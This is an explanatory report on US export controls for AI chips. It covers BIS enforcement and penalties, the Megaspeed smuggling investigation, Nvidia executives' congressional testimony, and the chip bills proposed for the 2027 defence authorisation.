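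The administration has asked Congress to nearly double BIS's budget, from $235 million in fiscal 2026 to $450 million in 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The money would pay for about 290 more agents and 40 more officers abroad. It is hard to judge whether these numbers are right, because GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last done bureau-wide workforce planning in 2016. BIS's funded positions grew from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, but it spent most of its recent funding increases on Russia controls and a new office for technology supply chains.

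BIS has also lost up to 50 skilled employees in 18 months, including semiconductor and enforcement experts, according to estimates by former officials cited in RedState. Commerce assigned some agents to Lutnick's personal security, typically three or four at a time. It acknowledged the temporary assignments, citing threats against him, and said it had increased the number of agents, without giving figures. On 20 November 2026 the department's inspector general opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

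Foreign customs officers intercept some shipments. In October 2026 Malaysia seized 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million at its main airport, after a similar seizure of 72 in June, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Malaysian officials said the shippers had falsely declared the 30 servers as electric components.

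### What can a violation cost?

Under the Export Control Reform Act, the maximum civil penalty for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is larger. The fixed sum, which is adjusted for inflation, was about $374,000 in 2025. For AI servers, twice the value is usually larger. A seller that ships $20 million of them without a required licence could owe $40 million. BIS can generally impose a civil penalty without proving that the seller knew it was breaking the rules.

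Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. The maximum is $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. Prosecutors can add charges such as smuggling and money laundering.

BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from dealing in goods subject to the EAR and bars others from supplying those goods to it. A server maker under such an order could not buy Nvidia chips for any customer, including an American one. After certain convictions, an order can last ten years. BIS can also issue a renewable 180-day temporary order to prevent a violation it considers imminent.

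A company that reports its own violation can expect a lower penalty. In the most serious civil cases, BIS's guidelines start the penalty at up to the legal maximum, or up to half of that if the company disclosed the violation. BIS then considers factors such as the company's cooperation and the quality of its compliance programme. Disclosure generally earns the reduction only if the report arrives before the government learns of the violation, so a company that waits may lose it if journalists expose the violation first. Disclosure to BIS does not rule out prosecution, and the Justice Department expects companies to report possible crimes to it separately.

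The government usually has five years to bring a case. In February 2026 BIS's head of export enforcement, David Peters, encouraged Congress to extend that to ten. A company deciding whether to disclose an old sale might therefore be unable to rely on the five-year limit.

### Who has paid, and for what?

The table compares three corporate settlements with the largest chip-smuggling prosecution. The penalties are from Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*, and the criminal charges are from Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*.

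| Case | Conduct | Knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence, July 2025 | Sold chip-design software to a Chinese military university that was using another name | Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer was | Guilty plea; $95 million to BIS, about $140 million in all |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Allegedly sent chipmaking equipment to China through another country without a licence | Civil case, so BIS did not need to prove intent | $252 million |
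| Bosch, June 2026 | Electronics and car software reached Huawei | BIS faulted the company's vigilance | $36 million |
| Three people linked to Super Micro, March 2026 | Allegedly sold servers to an intermediary that sent them on to China | Prosecutors allege deliberate deception | Criminal charges, not proved |

The civil fines depend heavily on the value of the goods. Applied Materials paid more than Cadence, although Cadence pleaded guilty to a crime. Applied Materials' $252 million fine was the legal maximum of twice the value of the shipments, which implies they were worth about $126 million. If the company had qualified for credit for voluntary disclosure, the starting point for its fine could have been $126 million at most.

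Kessler's written testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), called the penalties before Trump's second term "anemic". Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but a single large case can make up most of a year's total. In the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, BIS imposed a little over $258 million in civil penalties, nearly all of it on Applied Materials.

None of the three settlements concerned AI chips. The AI chip cases have mostly been prosecutions of individuals and small companies. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, of which at least $510 million went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. The $2.5 billion covers all the intermediary's purchases, though news reports sometimes give it as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors also say the defendants used replica servers to fool inspectors.

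In October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, over more than $300 million of servers. Other cases are much smaller, such as an indictment involving about 400 A100 chips and $3.89 million in payments from China (Combs, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang courts Washington amid China chip export debate*). By mid-November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

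### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the centre of the dispute within the administration, is not among those charged. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia had not visited, so the gap does not prove that Megaspeed smuggled any.

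According to Observer, Nvidia has said it investigated earlier allegations of diversion and found no evidence, and Huang told Bloomberg on 29 October that the company had counted every chip deployed at Megaspeed. That count would not show what happened to any chips Megaspeed bought but never installed.

Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department summarised in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, its agents visited Megaspeed with the Singapore authorities and interviewed Alice Huang, who ran the company and is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

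Singapore's authorities, who held their own inquiry in 2025, say they "received limited information or assistance" from US authorities, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six companies linked to it to the Entity List. It also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, which had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Alibaba called the listing an error and said Apex had never diverted controlled chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). BIS cited a significant risk of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof of smuggling.

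Chris McGuire said the listing would have "ZERO effect" because BIS did not apply a foreign direct product rule specifically to Megaspeed (HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), in German). He may be overstating this, because the listing covers everything subject to the EAR, which can already include foreign-made AI chips.

Journalists have found restricted hardware in China at companies with ties to Alice Huang. Zhao, Wee and colleagues, in *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, used corporate filings to identify nearly 400 servers at three companies. Most contain H100s or H200s, and 28 contain Blackwell chips. Bloomberg separately found a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre, which a Chinese company had pledged as collateral for a loan. It found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted the Blackwell servers there, according to Korea JoongAng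 Daily's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data center linked to Alice Huang*.

### What Nvidia's executives said under oath

When controlled chips may have reached China, US officials can investigate the companies that bought them. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Singapore police were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

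Two House committees questioned Huang under oath on 1 December and released a 253-page record three days later. By their count, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times (EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026)). He did not know how many chips Megaspeed and its affiliates had bought. He said Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge", and that Nvidia's investigations and site visits had not substantiated the allegations. He repeatedly said Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, was responsible for export compliance and customer checks, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

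The same committees interviewed Teter on 2 December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) is the Republican majority's selection from his testimony and may omit context. Asked whether Huang had wanted him to contact the government about Megaspeed as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter reportedly said one "must consider the possibility". He did ask BIS enforcement officials about the investigation, and they replied that discussing it would be "highly unusual".

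According to the committee, Teter also said that in early 2026 he had shared BIS's draft conditions for H200 sales with Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly other Chinese companies, and passed their edits back to the government. He reportedly questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered, though the H200 policy bars military users and companies on the Entity List.

The testimony conflicts on when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The joint statement dates Nvidia's "no sell" decision to June 2025, and Huang gave the same month at the Senate Banking Committee's public hearing on 3 December. The House committee says Teter testified that he directed the block in October 2025. McGuire says Megaspeed kept buying chips after it went on the list, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026).

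Huang told the senators that the ban followed a visit at which some Megaspeed employees did not want Nvidia's staff to examine their systems. He said he learned of the government's investigations "sometime in 2024" but heard about the ban only later, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He acknowledged that Megaspeed may have been smuggling chips in 2025 but said he did not believe it had.

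The House Intelligence Committee has asked Huang to attend a classified hearing on 9 December, eight days before Lutnick's Senate testimony. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia influenced Commerce's handling of Megaspeed.

### What Nvidia has changed

On 17 November Nvidia announced an export control committee, and its existing trade compliance team will report to it (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*). It is a board committee called the National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, according to the Chinese state media report *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (Global Times, 2026). Nvidia has also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence.

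The compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Reporting to the board matters because the officer may have to investigate decisions Huang took part in. Nvidia also says it will require customers to use software that tracks its chips.

### How much checking is enough?

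A buyer's signed promise not to resell is weak protection. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack found in Shanghai, says it delivered the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 as a sample. It says it had every required permit and an agreement barring resale to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The rack still reached China, even though this type can weigh more than 1.5 tonnes. Gigabyte may have met its legal duties, since the public evidence does not show that it had reason to doubt the customer.

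Inspections can fail too, as the alleged use of replica servers shows. A seller needs to match the serial numbers it finds against everything the customer has bought, including purchases through other suppliers. Teter reportedly said that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. BIS has not said how many missing chips are acceptable, but a seller that cannot account for missing chips needs to resolve that doubt before it ships more.

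When a chipmaker stops selling to a customer, the other firms that sell its chips also need to know. Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server makers that supply Southeast Asia about its more recent block on companies linked to Alice Huang. If it didn't, the blocked companies could have kept buying Nvidia chips in those makers' servers.

Dell stopped selling to Aperia, another Singapore cloud company, in February 2025 because it suspected diversion, according to Denar's Macedonian-language summary of Bloomberg's reporting. By then, 22 servers Dell had sold to Aperia were apparently already in Shanghai.

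Huang told senators that the smuggling happens "down the road from our customers' customers' customers". BIS's published settlements give little guidance on how far beyond its direct customers a chipmaker must check. The Justice Department may establish whether Megaspeed diverted chips, but a conviction would not necessarily establish what Nvidia should have noticed, or when.

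## What would Congress write into law?

BIS has never said how far down the supply chain a chipmaker must look for smugglers, and lawmakers of both parties no longer want to leave such decisions to it. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026, the day Huang testified in the Senate, Tim Scott became the last senior lawmaker to agree to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill. As of 4 December 2026, none of the bills below was law.

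| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main effect | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Mast (Republican); Banks (Republican) and Warren (Democrat) | Bans the best chips for China and puts conditions on other sales | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Huizenga (Republican) and Foster (Democrat) | Requires checks on where exported chips are | Cleared for the defence bill |
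| MATCH Act | Ricketts (Republican) and Kim (Democrat) | Restricts chipmaking equipment, including allies' machines | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lawler and McCormick (Republicans) | Lets BIS license remote use of chips | Passed the House only |
| GAIN AI Act | Banks and Warren | Gives American buyers priority | Left out of the previous defence bill |

### Who should decide?

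Over eight months in 2025, the administration blocked the H20, then licensed it, then announced sales of the much stronger H200, all without a vote in Congress. A statute would make such reversals harder. The sponsors want one for different reasons. Banks presents AI OVERWATCH as a way to preserve Trump's ban on selling China the best chips, while Warren wants to limit what Trump has allowed.

BIS's handling of the H200 licences has added to lawmakers' distrust. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that Commerce defended its discussions of the licence conditions, which drew edits from Chinese buyers, as "longstanding practice". It also cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October while on a US export blacklist.

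Supporters also cite the precedent of major arms sales, which Congress has reviewed since 1976. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, wants the same process for AI chips. Mast told Roll Call that Huang could sell to anyone he liked if the chips were only for video games, but that these chips would shape future warfare.

The case for leaving the decision to the executive is that officials can act quickly, judge technical details and trade concessions with Beijing. Sacks made the last of these arguments against AI OVERWATCH in January. A ban would stop a president from offering chips in negotiations, which is what many of its supporters want. That limit could also help a president resist Chinese pressure.

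In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman instead argues that a mistake written into statute can last for years. He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. Congress did not let the president loosen those rules until January 2013.

The comparison fits some bills better than others. The satellite law affected sales to friendly countries, while AI OVERWATCH mainly concerns China and other adversaries. Foreign satellite makers could also replace American ones more easily than Huawei can replace Nvidia today. But the Chip Security Act would apply to chips sent to any foreign country, so a German buyer who disliked the tracking would have a reason to look for another supplier.

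### AI OVERWATCH: a ban and a review

The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) reproduces the full text that Mast offered in June 2026. The text would ban sales to restricted companies of any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 21,000, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. The ban would cover Blackwell chips but not the H200, which has a TPP of about 15,832 and a performance density of a little over 19.

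For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the ban would start much lower, at a TPP of 4,800, or less for chips with high performance density. Nvidia could therefore apply to sell China an H200 but not a new chip with a third of its computing power. The lower threshold would stop the limit from rising as older chips come to seem harmless next to newer ones.

Other covered chips would need individual licences. The text adds a test based on memory and data-exchange speed, so the H20 would be covered even though it falls outside today's published thresholds. BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application, the proposed conditions, the quantity and the buyer's name at least 30 days before approving a sale. The notice period would be 60 days for submissions between 10 July and 7 September, which usually includes a congressional recess.

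Congress could block the sale by enacting a joint resolution within 30 days. But a president who favours the sale can veto the resolution, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. Because the president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to act, both chambers would have to vote within about two weeks to leave time for an override. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him.

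The certifications could matter more. BIS would have to certify that the government has no information indicating that the buyer supports China's military, intelligence or surveillance work, directly or indirectly. That would be hard to certify for Tencent or Alibaba while both are on the Pentagon's list. BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce American supply or the US lead in total computing power.

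Mast's text would also cancel existing licences and make BIS refuse new ones until two weeks after Commerce sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". It sets no deadline for the strategy, so the ban could last indefinitely if Commerce were slow to deliver it. The strategy would have to consider whether China would reduce its own chip production if it could buy American chips, which Huang and his critics dispute.

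BIS could not change the chip thresholds until 24 months after it submitted the strategy, and it would first have to consult Congress and win a majority vote among the export-control agencies. The argument for technical judgement is strongest here, because Nvidia fitted the H20 to the 2023 test within months, and two years is long enough for a company to design another chip around a fixed limit. BIS could still tighten controls under its existing powers, so the bill mostly restricts its ability to loosen them.

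In return, an American company that qualifies as a "trusted United States person" could send chips to its own data centres outside the D:5 countries and Macau without the licences that sections 742.6 and 744.23 require. It would need to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, limit ownership by entities in adversary countries to 10 percent, and pass annual audits or make annual attestations. The June text does not mention section 744.24, which BIS created in November, so a trusted company could still need a licence to serve large Chinese customers.

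The version in the defence bill may differ considerably from Mast's. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips, whereas Mast's ban has no end date. It mentions certifications to Congress, but no power to block a licence. Eastland reports that the bill also aims to stop Chinese AI companies from using chips remotely in overseas data centres. Until negotiators publish the final text, a company cannot tell whether Congress will get a vote on individual sales.

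The White House has not endorsed the bill, though it supplied some of the provisions on overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

### The Chip Security Act

Huizenga's Chip Security Act would require covered data-centre chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them. Customs officers and auditors have trouble finding a server after it has changed hands several times. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. John Moolenaar argued that the bill follows the location-verification idea in Trump's AI Action Plan (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*).

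Huizenga's June text is in a separate House Rules Committee document, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would give Commerce 210 days to recommend mechanisms, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue a final rule. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the final rule would be due by the end of 2027.

Commerce could accept a mechanism that isn't electronic, such as regular inspections or a reliable company's statements that all its chips are accounted for. It could also keep a record of each chip's location and user, and require companies to report chips whose location they could not confirm. The duty would fall on designers such as Nvidia and on sellers and operators, but not on a foundry that only makes the chips. The requirement would apparently cover chips already abroad only if they were moved to another country or their user or use changed.

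### How a chip can prove where it is

The text also allows "ping-based location verification", which uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore checks a chip that should be in Johor:

1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip.
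4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in ordinary optical fibre, and the message has to go both ways. The calculation is therefore:

Maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A reply after 3 milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away. Servers in other cities can narrow the area, because each reply time sets a maximum distance from that server and the chip must be within all of those distances.

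A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. Using a VPN to disguise the chip's internet address only adds time. Some radio links and special fibres are faster than ordinary fibre, so a cautious checker would allow 150 kilometres of distance for each millisecond the reply takes. The 3-millisecond reply would then show that the chip is at most 450 kilometres away, which still rules out China.

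The method works well for distinguishing Malaysia from China but poorly for locating a specific building. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, so the circle's radius is usually much larger than the true distance. Near a border, the method may not even identify the country. A 3-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not show that a chip was in Vietnam, because the Chinese border is less than 200 kilometres away.

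A slow reply might mean that the chip is in Shenzhen or that the network is congested. No reply might mean that the chip is in a warehouse, has broken or has been smuggled. If someone extracted the chip's secret key, a device in Johor could reply in place of a chip in China.

A location check would help BIS find smuggled chips, but even a perfect one would not show who is using them. If a data centre in Johor rented all its chips to ByteDance, every chip would pass, so operators would still have to investigate their tenants.

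### Nvidia's tracking software

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall. Nvidia weakened that objection on 30 November 2026, when it announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track processors' locations for US government audits.

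Nvidia's decision suggests that tracking is practical for cooperative customers. It is weaker evidence that tracking would work on smugglers, who may never run the software. To find their chips, someone would have to compare the chips that report with the chips Nvidia sold and investigate the missing ones. The requirement Eastland describes also applies only to neoclouds.

Security is a more serious objection, because a badly designed tracking system could give hackers a way in or reveal where a company keeps its most valuable machines. Huizenga's text would require Commerce to study such risks and to prioritize reducing them in any later enhancements. It also states that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require physical changes to hardware or a kill switch, which could disable a chip remotely, but it does not forbid a kill switch, because it separately preserves Commerce's powers under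 other laws.

That distinction is unlikely to reassure Beijing, which had alleged that the H20 contained backdoors even before Congress required any tracking. The allegation would be easier to believe if chips reported to a server that Washington trusts. Distrust inside China matters less if the aim is to keep advanced chips out, but it could spread to customers elsewhere. Huizenga's text would let Commerce waive the requirement, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if the requirement unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

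### The MATCH Act and allied equipment

The MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that Chinese factories need to make their own chips. The version introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), would give officials 60 days to list the most important machines and the Chinese factories of concern. American suppliers would then need a licence to sell those machines anywhere in China, and officials would deny applications as a matter of policy. Existing foreign-owned factories, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, would be exempt from this countrywide control.

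The United States would immediately start negotiating with allies that make such machines. After 150 days, or 240 with a waiver, officials would have to certify for each country either that it had adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy had failed. If diplomacy had failed, Commerce would apply American controls to that country's machines. The Dutch company ASML, which expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China, would face either Dutch restrictions or American ones.

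Allied companies might respond by removing American parts from their machines, as satellite makers did. To prevent this, the bill also covers machines that contain chips presumably made with US technology, which are much harder to avoid. The threat could still damage the cooperation that Kevin Wolf and Sullivan consider essential. The bill's preamble calls a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path".

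Eastland reports one concession to the industry. The original bill would have required officials to refuse permission to service restricted machines at the listed factories. The latest version requires permission but does not ban the service outright, so ASML's loss would depend partly on how officials use their discretion.

In July, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

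### Remote access and American buyers

The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce require licences for remote use of controlled equipment if that use could seriously threaten US security or foreign policy, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). A cloud company might then need a licence to rent chips to a Chinese customer, even if no chip crossed a border or was transferred. Unlike section 744.24, the bill could cover chips in the US, such as those in Virginia.

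The bill would also resolve much of the dispute over whether BIS has authority over rentals. The objection is that the power covers many kinds of equipment, and companies would not know which services needed a licence until BIS wrote the rules. The bill leaves BIS more discretion than the others do. WilmerHale confirms that it is not law, and Eastland does not list it among the three bills cleared for the defence package. The remote-access language in AI OVERWATCH, which McCormick supports, might achieve part of the same aim.

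The GAIN AI Act addressed a different complaint, that American companies were waiting for chips while Chinese buyers received them. A seller seeking an export licence would have had to certify four things, according to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*:

- it had offered the chips to American buyers first;
- it had no backlog of American orders and did not expect the export to cause one;
- foreign buyers were not getting better prices or terms;
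- the foreign buyer would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside its home market.

A chip seller could not easily guarantee the last of these. Opponents also doubted that there was a shortage and warned that the bill would push foreign customers towards rivals. The Senate included the bill in its defence bill for fiscal 2026, but negotiators left it out of the final version that December (MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions*). Nvidia had led the lobbying against it, with White House support. At the December 2026 hearing, Huang said the highest-end chips should go to American companies, and Banks asked why Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill.

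Banks says BIS put the bill's core principles into its January H200 rule, which requires sellers to certify that exports will not delay American orders. AI OVERWATCH would write a version of that requirement into law, so BIS could not end it by repealing the rule.

### The defence bill and the next Congress

Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of other measures often try to attach them to it. The House passed its fiscal 2027 version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Kasanmascheff reports that the chip provisions came from the Senate side and that the House version had nothing comparable. For the bill to become law, House and Senate negotiators must agree on one text, both chambers must pass it, and Trump must sign it or Congress must override his veto.

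When Mast and Moolenaar released Huang's interview on 4 December, they called for an export control law by the end of 2026, EconoTimes reports. The deadline is practical because bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and sponsors have to introduce them again.

Democrats will then control both chambers. Hakeem Jeffries, who is poised to become speaker, supports the Senate's chip restrictions and wants them in this year's defence bill, so the effort would probably continue even if it failed in December. Gregory Meeks introduced a stricter bill in December 2025 that would ban sales of the H200 itself, but he would have to reintroduce it.

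Members have announced more plans for investigations than for legislation. Meeks told WXXI News that he plans public hearings and wants to question Lutnick, Rubio, and Nvidia's executives and directors. Jim Himes, who is due to lead the House Intelligence Committee (Los Angeles Times' *Frustration mounts on Capitol Hill*), has promised to pursue the national security questions next year. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen wants quicker floor votes on bills with broad bipartisan support. Trump can still veto any bill they pass.
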